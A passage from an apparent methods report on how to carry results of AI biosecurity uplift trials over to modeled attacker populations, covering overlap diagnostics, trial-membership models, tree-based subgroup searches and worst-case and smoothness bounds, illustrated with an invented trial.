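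**Need for secrecy.** An attacker may avoid AI services that keep records, or disguise questions so heavily that the answers become less useful. Either would reduce uplift. Volunteers had no reason to do this, because they had consented to software that recorded their searches and AI conversations, and the models' safety classifiers were off. An attacker could instead download an open-weight model and run it privately. Zhang's taxonomy paper cites an estimate that such models trail the leading closed ones by six months to a year, so an attacker who wants privacy may have to use a less capable model.

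Secrecy could also increase uplift, because someone who is afraid to ask a human expert has more to gain from an AI system that answers similar questions. The trial partly reproduced this situation by blocking email and messaging for both groups and letting them read online forums but not post. Because these restrictions applied to everyone, the trial does not show how uplift changes when a person can ask for help.

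**Helpers and materials.** A knowledgeable helper could lower uplift by giving the same advice as the AI system, or raise it by having the practical skill to use AI advice that a novice could not follow. Scarce materials could also change uplift in either direction. If an attacker cannot obtain something essential, the chance of success may be zero with or without AI, in which case uplift is zero too. In the trial, volunteers who succeeded at cell culture needed a median of three attempts with AI and four without it, but the trial put no limit on attempts. AI could matter more to an attacker who has enough materials for only three. The trial also supplied the materials and ruled out helpers, so volunteers did not differ in either respect.

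A determined attacker who works in secret with poor equipment could gain less from AI than a student in a well-stocked laboratory. People sometimes argue that a trial must understate attackers' uplift because attackers are more determined than volunteers, but they are considering only one or two of the differences between the groups.

### Measuring stand-ins for motivation

Trials can record some of the traits through which harmful intent might affect results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that several of the experts its developers interviewed found it helpful to collect data on participants' cognitive or behavioral features, along with their education and experience. Hong and colleagues surveyed volunteers' perfectionism and self-efficacy, the belief that they can succeed at what they attempt. Self-efficacy averaged 3.8 in the internet group and 3.9 in the AI group on a five-point scale, with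 a standard deviation of 0.6 in each. Their subgroup analyses included neither trait, so they do not show whether more confident volunteers gained more from AI.

These surveys also took place at the fifth session, after random assignment, so a few days of work with or without AI could have changed how confident people felt. A future trial could measure such traits before assignment, perhaps by timing how long applicants persist at a frustrating practice task.

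However, recording persistence brings back part of the overlap problem. The most determined attackers may be more persistent than anyone who would join a paid summer study, in which case no volunteer would match their profiles, as in the last cell of the invented trial. An analyst could at least see this gap, and could also see how uplift changes with persistence among the people who did enroll.

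Working conditions are easier to vary than personality, because organizers can assign them. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest limiting time, leaving out some reagents or mislabeling samples, so that fewer people can finish without AI. If organizers imposed these constraints on a random half of each group, they could also measure how the constraints change uplift. They could likewise let a random half consult a helper. Each added condition leaves fewer people in each comparison, which is a serious drawback when only nine of 153 volunteers finished the core tasks.

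Trials cannot reproduce some other conditions of a real attack. Researchers can fine participants for suspicious searches but cannot threaten them with prison. Participants' questionnaire answers about risk may not predict what they would do in real danger. Payment can make volunteers work harder, but an attacker may keep going for years without pay and sacrifice a great deal.

Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects*, treat two situations separately. When researchers have measured a trait in the trial but not in the target population, as with persistence, the analyst can learn from the trial how the trait changes the effect and has to guess only how common it is among attackers. When researchers haven't measured the trait in the trial either, as with fear of arrest, the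 analyst has to guess both. Dahabreh and colleagues consider the method less useful when the problem comes from many unknown variables. Intent is closer to that case, since it may act in several ways at once.

Analysts can also check whether their conclusion would hold if the missing trait modified the effect as strongly as a trait they measured. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* develops this kind of benchmark, but using it here could give false reassurance. Hong and colleagues detected no change in uplift with biology experience, but their sample excluded experienced people. An analyst who assumed that intent matters no more than biology experience did in that sample would conclude that intent hardly matters, without any evidence about intent.

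### Differences and ratios

Whether a trait changes uplift also depends on whether the analyst expresses uplift as a difference or a ratio. The measured differences in the invented trial are 2, 4 and 5 percentage points, but in all three cases the success rate with AI is 1.5 times the rate without it. Skill and persistence are therefore effect modifiers for the difference but not for the ratio.

To carry over a difference from one population to another, an analyst needs overlap only on traits that modify the difference. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) concludes that this is likely to make differences easier to carry over than other measures. Other measures generally require adjusting for every trait that predicts success and differs between the two populations, even those that don't affect the difference.

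A trait can predict success without detectably changing AI's effect. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a nonverbal reasoning test had 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture, but there was no sign that AI's effect depended on the score (P = 0.90). The estimate was imprecise, and the statistical test concerned odds ratios rather than differences in success rates. If AI really changed the success rate by the same amount at every score, an analyst could apply that difference to attackers without knowing how well they reason.

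To carry over a ratio, the analyst also needs the attackers' success rate without AI:

uplift = (ratio − 1) × success rate without AI.

If AI multiplies attackers' success rate by 1.5, the uplift is 1 percentage point for attackers who succeed 2% of the time without AI and 20 points for those who succeed 40% of the time. For those who succeed 80% of the time, the result would be an impossible success rate of 120%. Using an odds ratio avoids impossible results, but calculating the uplift still requires the success rate without AI.

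Nobody observes how often attackers succeed without AI. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson, 2022) derives the ratio method for a population in which everyone receives the old treatment and researchers record the outcomes. No comparable record exists for attackers, whose failed attempts may never come to light, and some attackers may already use AI. The method can allow for a mixture of treatments, but only by assuming that the measured covariates account for the relevant differences between people who did and did not receive the old one. It still requires positivity, which fails if intent is a covariate, because no volunteer has harmful intent. An analyst who carries over a ratio therefore also has to leave intent out of the covariates and assume that it does not change the ratio.

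An analyst cannot safely assume that both the ratio of success rates with and without AI and the difference between them carry over from volunteers to attackers. Let *p* be the volunteers' success rate without AI and *q* the attackers'. If AI multiplies both rates by the same ratio *R*, it raises the volunteers' rate by *p*(*R* − 1) and the attackers' by *q*(*R* − 1). These increases are equal only if *R* is 1, meaning that AI has no effect, or if *p* equals *q*. If harmful intent makes people more successful without AI, and AI has any effect, at least one of the two assumptions is false.

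Medical researchers often expect ratios to be more stable than differences. Dahabreh and colleagues see no logical reason for this to hold in general and advise judging each case separately. The essay on Harrell's website favors measures such as odds ratios because they have been remarkably constant across patient groups in many published trials. This evidence comes from medical treatments and may not apply to AI access.

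The choice between measuring uplift as a ratio or as a difference can also reverse a comparison between attackers, such as the one Chan and colleagues make between states and less capable actors. Suppose AI raises a lone novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% and a well-equipped group's from 50% to 60%. The novice has the larger ratio (2 versus 1.2), but the group has the larger gain in percentage points (10 versus 1).

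The difference between success rates with and without AI is the most convenient measure to carry over from volunteers to attackers, because we can use it to estimate the attackers' uplift without knowing their success rate. But harmful intent could change that difference. If determination doubles a person's chance of success either way, rates of 4% without AI and 6% with AI become 8% and 12%, and the uplift rises from 2 to 4 percentage points.

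## Checking which attackers the sample covers

An analyst who leaves intent out of the attacker profiles still has to check which profiles occur among the volunteers. Statisticians call such checks "overlap diagnostics", and they range from comparing minimums and maximums to fitting thousands of decision trees. All of them require covariates for both the volunteers and a modeled sample of attackers, and most don't use data on task performance.

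### One covariate at a time

The simplest check compares the range of each covariate among the volunteers with its range among the modeled attackers. If the attackers have up to five years of laboratory practice and no volunteer has more than two weeks, the trial has no data on most of that range. More elaborate checks cannot change this, because no volunteer fits any profile that includes a year of practice.

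The invented trial passes this check for both skill and persistence.

Analysts often also compare averages using the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' means divided by a typical standard deviation. Partial skill occurs in 20% of the volunteers and 40% of the attackers, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. High persistence occurs in 20% of the volunteers and 50% of the attackers, a difference of about 0.66. Weighting could correct differences of this size if every profile had volunteers, but the averages don't show whether every profile does. They would be the same if the 40 partially skilled volunteers were also the 40 highly persistent ones, even though the last cell would then contain 40 people instead of none.

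Parikh, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Who Are We Missing?*, criticize these comparisons for looking at each covariate's distribution separately. They add that an analyst who checks many covariates may get false alarms, or find mismatches on covariates that don't influence the effect.

### Counting combinations

Cross-tabulation means counting the volunteers and attackers with each combination of covariate values. A combination with attackers but no volunteers is a gap in the sample. In the invented trial, cross-tabulation shows that one combination, which accounts for 20% of attackers, has no volunteers.

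The analyst should count the volunteers with each profile separately in the AI group and the baseline group, because each profile must appear in both. When organizers assign people by coin flip, three volunteers with the same profile have a one-in-four chance of all landing in the same group.

The counts also depend on where the analyst divides a numerical covariate. Suppose organizers measure persistence with a timed practice task and define high persistence as two hours or more. If the most persistent volunteer gave up after three hours, while the modeled attackers would go on for ten, the table can show many volunteers in the high-persistence cell even though none is nearly as persistent as the attackers. Narrower categories would expose the problem, but they would also create more cells to fill.

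### Estimating the probability of trial membership

When there are too many covariates for a readable table, analysts often reduce each person's covariates to one number, the estimated probability of belonging to the trial. Dahabreh and colleagues describe the usual procedure when the two groups come from separate sources, which is to append the target sample to the trial data and then model which people are trial participants. The analyst compares the estimated probabilities of volunteers and attackers. Attackers whose probability is close to zero, or lower than any volunteer's, indicate a gap in the sample's coverage.

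The table below shows the result for the 200 invented volunteers and 200 modeled attackers. The last column comes from a logistic regression on skill and persistence, with no interaction term.

| Profile | Volunteers | Attackers | Actual share of volunteers | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill, ordinary persistence | 120 | 60 | 67% | 70% |
| No skill, high persistence | 40 | 60 | 40% | 34% |
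| Partial skill, ordinary persistence | 40 | 40 | 50% | 43% |
| Partial skill, high persistence | 0 | 40 | 0% | 14% |

The model gives the empty profile a probability of 14% because it multiplies the effects of the two traits on the odds. A person with neither high persistence nor partial skill has odds of 2.32. High persistence multiplies those odds by 0.225 and partial skill multiplies them by 0.323, so a person with both has odds of about 0.17. A product of positive numbers is never zero, so the model cannot represent an empty cell and predicts about six volunteers in this one.

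An analyst who looks only for probabilities below, say, 5% will therefore see nothing wrong. Comparing the attackers' probabilities with the volunteers' works better in this case, because 40 attackers are at 14% and no volunteer is below 34%. Parikh and colleagues mention a common rule that keeps only members of the target sample whose probabilities fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the volunteers' probabilities. That rule would correctly remove those 40 attackers and no others.

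This success is partly luck. Suppose instead that the four profiles, in the same order, had 60, 120, 20 and 0 volunteers, and 80, 40, 40 and 40 attackers. The same kind of model would give the empty profile a probability of 27%, well inside the volunteers' range of 15% to 68%, so the percentile rule would keep all the attackers, including the 40 whose profile has no volunteers. A careful analyst might still notice that no volunteer has a probability of exactly 27% when there are only four profiles, but with ten covariates, volunteers with quite different combinations would probably have similar values and hide the gap.

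Adding an interaction between skill and persistence solves the problem here by lowering the estimate for the empty profile to zero. But ten covariates have 45 pairs and 120 triples, and the analyst has to know which interactions to include. For this reason, Parikh and colleagues object that the results can depend heavily on the choice of model. They also point out that a low probability does not describe who is missing.

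Any fixed cutoff has another problem. Dahabreh and colleagues explain that separately obtained samples form a mixture with arbitrary proportions. If the analyst simulated 2,000 attackers instead of 200, the volunteers' share of the best-covered profile would drop from 67% to 17%, even though the trial was the same. A cutoff of 5% therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the sizes of the two samples.

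### Tipton's generalizability index

The statistician Elizabeth Tipton proposed summarizing the comparison of probabilities in one number between 0 and 1. The analyst sorts the estimated probabilities into bins and computes

index = Σⱼ √(*v*ⱼ × *t*ⱼ),

where *v*ⱼ is the share of volunteers in bin *j* and *t*ⱼ is the share of the target population in it. An index of 1 means that the two distributions are identical, and 0 means that they have no bin in common. By Tipton's rule of thumb, 0.9 or more is very high, 0.8 to 0.9 is high, and anything below 0.5 is low.

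If each of the four invented profiles has its own bin, the index is

√(0.6 × 0.3) + √(0.2 × 0.3) + √(0.2 × 0.2) + √(0 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87.

So the trial gets a high rating even though it has no data on a fifth of the attackers. The empty cell adds nothing to the sum, but the other three cells match well enough to keep the total high.

If no bin mixes covered and uncovered profiles, the index cannot exceed √(1 − *u*), where *u* is the uncovered share. An index of 0.9 then allows an uncovered share of up to 19%, and an index of 0.8 allows up to 36%. If a bin does mix them, as in the second version of the example, this limit no longer holds. So although a low index is a good reason to worry, a high index is weak evidence that every attacker profile has volunteers.

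### The convex hull and the nearest volunteers

The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng proposed a geometric test that does not require a model of membership. The analyst treats each volunteer as a point, with one axis per covariate, and finds the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. In two dimensions, the hull is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. Estimating uplift for an attacker outside the hull requires extrapolation.

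Partial skill and high persistence each score 1, and their absence scores 0. The invented volunteers are at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), so their hull is a triangle. The two coordinates add up to at most 1 everywhere in this triangle. The empty profile is outside it, at (1, 1), because its coordinates add up to 2.

With more covariates, a computer can answer the question without drawing the shape. It looks for a weighted average of volunteers that matches the attacker on every covariate, using weights that sum to one and are never negative. To match an attacker with both traits, all the weight would have to go to volunteers who are both partially skilled and highly persistent, and there are none. (A linear regression can get around this with negative weights, which Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, treat as a sign of extrapolation.)

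When every covariate is yes-or-no, the hull test always agrees with cross-tabulation, because each combination of answers is a corner of a cube and no corner is an average of the others. The hull test becomes useful with numerical covariates such as age, where exact matches are rare. If two volunteers aged 30 and 40 are otherwise alike, an attacker aged 35 who shares their other traits lies inside the hull even if no volunteer matches exactly.

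The hull can also enclose large empty regions. Suppose a trial recruited complete beginners and people with ten years of practice. An attacker with five years would pass the test, although no volunteer has similar experience. If Chan and colleagues are right that people with some training gain more than beginners or experts, an analyst who drew a straight line between the two groups would miss the highest uplift.

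King and Zeng therefore also measure how far each target case is from the participants. They use Gower's distance, which is the average difference across covariates after dividing each difference by that covariate's range. The attackers in the empty cell share one of their two traits with 80 of the volunteers, at a distance of 0.5, and neither trait with the other 120, at a distance of 1. An analyst can report the distance to the nearest volunteer or the share of volunteers within a chosen distance.

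The average weights every covariate equally, so a short distance can be misleading. An attacker who matches a volunteer on nine yes-or-no covariates and differs on the tenth is 0.1 away. If the tenth is laboratory skill, and skill determines whether AI advice is usable, the volunteer's uplift is a poor estimate of the attacker's.

### Searching for the missing subgroup

A distance or a probability flags individual attackers, but to decide whom to recruit next, organizers need a description of a group, such as "partial skill and high persistence". Decision trees can provide one because they divide people into subgroups with a series of simple questions about their covariates.

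The PoRT (positivity regression trees) algorithm is one such search. Its developers designed it to compare treated and untreated people, but an analyst can use trial membership in place of treatment. The algorithm grows a tree for each covariate, then for each pair, and so on up to a limit the analyst sets, which is pairs by default. It flags any reasonably large subgroup that consists almost entirely of trial members or almost entirely of nonmembers. By default, the subgroup must contain at least 5% of the combined sample, and either members or nonmembers must make up less than 5% of the subgroup.

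In the invented trial, the first round finds nothing, as volunteers make up 33% of all partially skilled people and 29% of all highly persistent people. In the second round, the algorithm flags the subgroup of people who are both partially skilled and highly persistent, and reports both traits. This subgroup has 40 people, a tenth of the combined sample, and none of them are volunteers.

The default settings would miss a gap that appears only when three covariates combine, or one that makes up less than 5% of the combined sample. An analyst can loosen both limits, but a wider search also finds more subgroups that are empty by chance. The cutoff on membership has the same weakness as before, because with 100 simulated attackers for every volunteer, almost any subgroup would seem to have too few volunteers.

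Parikh and colleagues developed a different method, Rashomon Set of Optimal Trees (ROOT), while studying medication for opioid use. They call a group underrepresented if including it makes the estimated effect in the target population imprecise, so ROOT uses the trial's outcomes as well as everyone's covariates. It searches for a rule that keeps some profiles in the target population and drops others to minimize the variance of the estimate.

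The search builds about 5,000 trees. Each tree splits people on randomly chosen covariates and marks the resulting branches "keep" or "drop", accepting a split only if it lowers the variance of the whole estimate. The analyst retains the best 5 to 15 trees and lets them vote on each profile. A single simple tree then summarizes the vote in terms a reader can follow. (The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which several people give different accounts of the same event.)

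Dropping a profile works well when it has very few volunteers. Suppose two highly persistent volunteers with partial skill had joined the invented trial, one with AI and one without. Together they would have to represent 40 attackers, so each would need a weight of 20, while no other volunteer's weight exceeds 1.5. The two would account for 83% of the sum of the squared weights, which largely determines the variance if outcomes vary about equally in every profile. Dropping their profile would make the trial about as informative as one with 160 equally weighted volunteers, up from 42 if the profile were kept.

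ROOT can fail when no trial participant has a given profile. Its variance formula adds up terms for trial participants only, so an empty profile contributes nothing whether a tree keeps or drops it. Parikh and colleagues assume that people with any profile have some chance of taking part, and acknowledge that this may not hold when a trial systematically excludes people. An analyst should therefore look for empty profiles before using ROOT to find sparse ones.

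*Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates* (Liu, McGrath and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to outcomes that take time to occur. Its method distinguishes groups that were rare when a trial began from groups that became rare because members dropped out. The paper applies the method to a job training trial and a national sample of eligible adults. The estimated effect on finding work within two years was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −10.5 to 15.9. Limiting the target to reliably covered subgroups made the interval 60% narrower. In an eight-week laboratory trial, an analyst could use the method to learn whether some kinds of people never enrolled or enrolled and left.

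Liu and colleagues define underrepresentation by imprecision. As they note, their method therefore does not flag a profile that is rare in the trial if its members' outcomes are nearly certain, because a few people are then enough for a precise estimate. This is a concern for misuse trials because most participants fail. If both of the added volunteers failed, ROOT would multiply their large weights by outcomes of zero, and the estimated variance would hardly change. The profile would look well covered after two failures, which are quite likely even if the true success rate is 15%.

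### Why more covariates mean less overlap

Ten yes-or-no covariates make 1,024 possible profiles. A trial with 153 participants, like the one by Hong and colleagues, could cover at most 153 of them, and at most 76 could have volunteers both with and without AI. If all profiles were equally common and people enrolled at random, about 142 profiles would have at least one volunteer, but only about five would have volunteers in both groups.

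Recruiting more people would fill more cells, but *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes a separate problem that remains at any sample size. The paper compares treated and untreated people, but the mathematics also applies to attackers and volunteers. Each added covariate makes it easier to predict which group a person belongs to, an intuition also given in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Once that prediction is nearly certain for some profile, the two groups barely overlap there.

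D'Amour and colleagues turn this into a limit on how much the two groups can differ. Let *b* be the largest allowed ratio between a profile's share among attackers and its share among volunteers, and let *p* be the number of covariates. If the covariates are uncorrelated among volunteers, a version of their result adapted to transport is

average difference in means ≤ √((*b* − 1)/*p*),

measured in the volunteers' standard deviations. In samples of equal size, a membership probability of at least 5% corresponds to a *b* of 19. The two groups can then differ by at most 1.34 standard deviations per covariate, on average, when there are 10 covariates, and by at most 0.42 when there are 100.

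As an analyst adds covariates, overlap remains only if attackers and volunteers are more and more alike on the typical covariate, or if the covariates are so strongly correlated that each new one adds little information. Neither assumption is safe, because attackers may differ from paid student volunteers in training, persistence, caution and working conditions all at once.

D'Amour and colleagues offer one solution. If membership depends on the covariates only through a short summary, overlap on that summary guarantees overlap on the full list. In an uplift trial, the condition would hold if, once an analyst knew a person's skill and persistence, nothing else on the list helped predict whether they were a volunteer or an attacker.

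### Overlap with an assumed population

Because the attackers come from a model, every diagnostic measures overlap between the volunteers and somebody's assumptions.

The most consequential assumption may be an unstated one, that attackers' traits are independent of each other. Suppose a threat assessment estimates that 40% of attackers have partial skill and 50% are highly persistent, but doesn't estimate how many are both. An analyst who simulates attackers by drawing each trait independently will give both traits to 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of them, which is the share in the invented example. If the persistent attackers tend to be the ones who acquired skills, the share could be as high as 40%. If no attacker has both traits, it is zero. With the same two estimates and the same 200 volunteers, the uncovered share could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

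Drawing each covariate independently causes more problems as the number of covariates grows. The simulation will produce combinations that no real attacker has, such as an insider with years of practice and no scientific education. These simulated attackers match no volunteer, so they inflate the uncovered share. The analyst can reduce the problem by specifying a few complete attacker types, but then has to defend the choice of types. Either way, it makes sense to repeat the diagnostics with several attacker models and report how much the uncovered share changes.

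The covariates also have to mean the same thing in both groups. Ling and colleagues recommend checking whether both data sources measure each covariate comparably. They cite an analysis of addiction treatment trials whose investigators chose nine variables after considering what the trial and patient data had in common. A misuse trial might record persistence as attendance at scheduled sessions, while in a threat assessment the word means working for years despite setbacks. Treating the two as the same covariate would create only apparent overlap between the groups.

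### What outsiders can check

People outside the trial team usually have only the published table of participant characteristics, which summarizes each covariate separately. They can do a range check if the table gives minimums and maximums, but many tables give only averages and standard deviations. Cross-tabulation, the hull test and the tree searches all require a record for each participant.

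The separate totals for two traits limit how many volunteers can have both. If *a* of *n* volunteers have one trait and *b* have the other, the number with both is at least *a* + *b* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. In the invented trial, these limits are 0 and 40, so the separate totals would not show that the cell is empty.

The limits are more informative for common traits. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 81% of participants were undergraduates and 84% scored 10 or less on the biology survey, so at least 65% were undergraduates with low scores. People who were not undergraduates and scored above 10 might be more relevant to some threat models, but from these two percentages we can tell only that they made up between 0 and 16% of participants.

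Organizers could answer such questions without releasing individual records. They could publish counts for the few combinations that matter most to risk assessments, with separate counts for the AI and baseline groups. Very small counts might identify a participant, but a table that shows only whether each combination is present in each group would still show outsiders where the gaps are.

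## Narrowing the attacker population and bounding the rest

If diagnostics show that a fifth of the modeled attackers resemble no volunteer in the trial, the analyst can estimate uplift only for attackers whose profiles occur in the trial. The analyst can also keep all the attackers and report a range of possible uplifts instead of a single number. Neither option requires a statistical model of the missing profiles.

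### Answering only for the covered attackers

The three profiles with volunteers account for 80% of the invented attackers. Their average uplift is 3.5 points, the same figure that rescaling the weights produced, but the analyst now reports it only for those attackers.

Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, uses the term "transportable population" for the members of a target population who had some chance of entering the trial, given the traits that modify the effect. This group depends on which traits modify the effect, whether or not researchers recorded them, so an analyst cannot enlarge it by deleting a trait such as persistence from the data.

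Readers of a narrowed result need to know which attackers it leaves out. For the invented trial, an adequate statement would be: "AI access raises the success rate by an average of 3.5 percentage points among the 80% of modeled attackers whose profiles occur in the trial. The other 20% combine partial laboratory skill with high persistence. No volunteer had both traits, so the trial provides no estimate for them." The report should also explain whether the recruitment rules excluded such people and where the 20% figure came from, since it is an assumption about attackers.

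The argument for narrowing is that every success rate in the answer comes from people who attempted the task. The analyst must still assume exchangeability for the covered profiles, and Dahabreh and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several assumed violations of it. But the analyst makes no claim about people with both traits.

The case against narrowing the population is that the omitted attackers may matter most. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 attackers who each try once, AI access adds 28 successes among the 800 whose profiles the trial covers. If *d* is 14 points, AI access adds another 28 among the remaining 200, so a fifth of the attackers account for half of the added successes. Nobody knows whether *d* is that high, but uplift trials tend to leave out skilled people, who may be the main concern in a threat assessment.

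A safety decision affects the omitted attackers too, whatever the analyst reports. Zivich and colleagues make this point about their testing clinic, where the trial data covered only men. The clinic still has to choose what to offer women. If it therefore offers the new test kits only to men, and the kits work at least as well for women, it may create or prolong an inequality. The clinic can at least treat the two groups differently, but an AI company that releases a model to the public cannot withhold it from persistent people with partial skill. If the company bases the release on the figure of 3.5 points, it is acting as if *d* were 3.5 too.

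### Lu and Basu's framework

*Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (Lu and Basu, 2024) starts with a result for a narrower population and then returns to the full one. It divides the target population into three groups. Unrepresented people have no counterpart in the trial, or none in one of its treatment groups. Underrepresented people have so few counterparts that those participants would need extreme weights. Everyone else is well represented.

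Lu and Basu estimate the effect in the well-represented group by weighting, and assume that the average effect in the other two groups combined is *k* times as large. If *p* is the well-represented share of the target population, then

average effect = (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *k*) × effect in the well-represented group.

The trial provides no value for *k*, so the analyst tries a range of values and checks whether the conclusion survives.

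Lu and Basu applied the method to a trial that compared two medications for opioid addiction, buprenorphine and methadone. The target population was 166,270 people in a national record of treatment admissions. The unrepresented group, 2% of the population, were people the trial had excluded because they were pregnant or under 18. Another 8% were underrepresented, and the largest subgroup they name is 4,456 Black patients aged 55 to 64 who neither injected drugs nor depended on other drugs. The remaining 90% were well represented, a share that Lu and Basu chose in advance.

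In that group, the share of patients who completed treatment differed by 26.4 percentage points between the two medications (95% confidence interval 19.6 to 33.1). Lu and Basu varied *k* from −2 to 2, which by the formula gives a difference of 18.5 to 29.0 points for the full population. Even the low end is well above the 10 points they regard as clinically meaningful. The conclusion holds across this range mainly because the poorly covered groups are small.

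In the invented trial, the same method gives 2.8 + 0.7*k* points, or 1.4 to 4.2 as *k* goes from −2 to 2. The description of the missing attackers is worth copying, but the multiplier *k* works poorly for misuse trials. Suppose AI does nothing for novices because they lack the skill to use its advice, while people with some skill gain 20 points. The covered uplift is zero, and *k* times zero is zero for every *k*, so the analysis would look robust while missing the only attackers whom AI helps. This could easily happen in practice, because the novices in the largest laboratory trial showed no clear uplift on the core tasks.

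Huang avoids the problem by using a difference instead of a multiple. Treating a narrowed result as the answer for everyone produces an error equal to the omitted share times the difference in average effect between covered and omitted people. In the invented trial, this is 0.2 × (3.5 − *d*), where *d* is the average effect among omitted people. The analyst can then ask how large *d* must be to change a decision. If a company would add safeguards once average uplift reached 5 points, *d* would have to be 11, because 2.8 + 0.2 × 11 = 5. People with experience of such laboratory work can discuss whether a gain of 11 points is plausible more easily than they can discuss a value of *k*.

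Huang also proposes a summary number, the overlap robustness value, and illustrates it with an experiment that gave cash grants to young adults in northern Uganda. Participants had to write an application and pass a screening, so less motivated people and those without useful connections were probably missing. Weighted to the region's population, the estimated effect of the grants was 207 more hours of vocational training, with a robustness value of 0.37. This means the average effect would fall to zero if 37% of the population were missing from the experiment and whether a person was missing explained 37% of the variation in individual effects. For cash earnings, the value was only 0.18. Huang acknowledges that each value describes just one combination of missing share and strength. An analyst with an explicit attacker model already has the share, so solving for *d* is simpler and easier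 to explain.

### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can work out which values of *d* are possible under a stated assumption, instead of trying different values. The data and the assumption together limit the answer to a range, which economists call partial identification. The table gives the range under each of four assumptions in the invented trial.

| Assumption about the empty cell | Range of *d* (points) | Average uplift for all attackers (points) |
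|---|---|---|
| None, except that success is yes or no | −100 to 100 | −17.2 to 22.8 |
| AI access never hurts | 0 to 100 | 2.8 to 22.8 |
| Uplift never falls as skill or persistence rises | 5 to 100 | 3.8 to 22.8 |
| Uplift changes by at most 3 points per step in either covariate | 2 to 7 | 3.2 to 4.2 |

The range in the top row follows from the fact that a success rate must lie between 0 and 100%. The difference *d* is 100 points if attackers with both traits never succeed without AI and always succeed with it, and −100 points if they always succeed without AI and never succeed with it. The average uplift is 2.8 + 0.2*d*, so it lies between −17.2 and 22.8 points.

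In general, if the covered profiles contribute *c* and the uncovered share is *u*, the average uplift lies between *c* − *u* and *c* + *u*. This interval is 2*u* wide, which is 40 points here because *u* is 20%. If the analyst includes intent as a covariate, *u* is 100% and the interval runs from −100 to 100 points, so the trial does not narrow it.

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) traces this approach to Charles Manski and James Robins, who independently derived worst-case bounds around 1990. Those bounds allowed for hidden differences between treated and untreated people throughout the population, and they always included zero. The 2025 paper applies the worst case only to the part of the population without overlap, so its interval can exclude zero if that part is small enough.

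Their interval is only as wide as the uncovered share, which is half the width of the interval for the invented trial. They compare treated and untreated people, so a group without overlap still has outcomes under one of the two conditions, while an absent attacker profile has outcomes under neither. The expert biologists in Zhang's study are an intermediate case because they worked only without AI. If such experts succeeded 30% of the time, their uplift must lie between −30 and 70 points, a range of 100 points instead of 200.

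The worst-case interval in an uplift trial excludes zero only if the covered attackers' contribution (their share of the population times their average uplift) exceeds the uncovered share. If the average uplift among covered attackers is 3.5 percentage points, the uncovered share must be below about 3.4%. A trial with a small effect therefore needs almost complete coverage before worst-case bounds can show that AI helps at all.

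Huang objects that assumption-free bounds tend to be extremely wide, especially as the missing share grows. The trial cannot rule out the upper extreme for people it never observed, though it looks far-fetched, since no covered profile succeeds more than 15% of the time even with AI. An analyst who thinks 22.8 points is absurd has some belief about those people, and can state it and use it to narrow the bounds. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) allows any limits on the outcome, not only 0 and 100%. If specialists could defend a ceiling of 30% on the success rate of attackers with both traits, with or without AI, *d* would lie between −30 and 30, and the average uplift between −3.2 and 8.8 points.

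### If AI access never hurts

If AI access never lowers anyone's chance of success, *d* cannot be negative, and the lower end of the interval rises from −17.2 to 2.8 points. Because *d* is an average, this bound holds even if some attackers in the empty cell do worse with AI, provided that the others gain at least as much.

The best argument for this assumption is that people with AI access can ignore the AI and use the internet as before. That argument holds only if they can tell when to ignore it. An attacker who already has a workable method might abandon it because of bad advice, or spend weeks on a suggestion that doesn't work.

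A trial could refute the assumption for a covered profile by finding that people with AI reliably did worse than people without it. The laboratory trials of novices have not found this, and no result for novices would establish whether the assumption holds for people with partial skill.

The assumption is also of limited use for safety decisions. It rules out the possibility that AI makes attackers less dangerous on average but leaves the upper bound at 22.8 points, so it doesn't help a company determine whether uplift could exceed 5 points.

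An analyst can also make an assumption about how uplift is ordered across the profiles. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* describes a family of assumptions, which Manski and John Pepper introduced in 2000, that replace equalities between groups with inequalities. Here, the analyst would assume only that attackers with both traits gain at least as much as those with one. Partially skilled people of ordinary persistence gain 5 points, so *d* would be at least 5 and the average uplift at least 3.8. The covered profiles fit this assumption, since uplift rises with each trait. It could still fail in the empty cell, because people with both traits may be able to solve most problems without AI, much as Chan and colleagues expect of experts.

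The analyst could instead apply the ordering to success rates. If people with both traits succeed at least as often as people with only one, their success rate is at least 10% without AI and at least 15% with it. Then *d* is between −85 and 90 points, and the average uplift is between −14.2 and 20.8 points. This assumption is easier to believe than an ordering of uplifts, but it barely narrows the interval.

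### Limiting how fast uplift can change

To bring the upper end down substantially, the analyst has to assume that attackers in the empty cell resemble the volunteers to some degree. A smoothness assumption does this by limiting how much uplift can differ between similar profiles. In symbols, for any two profiles *x* and *x*′,

|uplift(*x*) − uplift(*x*′)| ≤ *L* × (number of steps between *x* and *x*′),

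where one step is a change in skill or in persistence, and the analyst chooses *L*. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

Suppose *L* is 3 points. The empty cell is one step from highly persistent people without skill, who gain 4 points, so *d* lies between 1 and 7. It is also one step from partially skilled people of ordinary persistence, who gain 5, so *d* lies between 2 and 8. People with neither trait gain 2 points and are two steps away, so *d* lies between −4 and 8. All three bounds must hold, so *d* lies between 2 and 7, and the average uplift lies between 2.8 + 0.4 = 3.2 and 2.8 + 1.4 = 4.2 points.

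Khan and colleagues prove that, under a Lipschitz condition, an analyst can always bound each missing profile directly from the covered ones. When several profiles are missing, the limits between one missing profile and another add no information.

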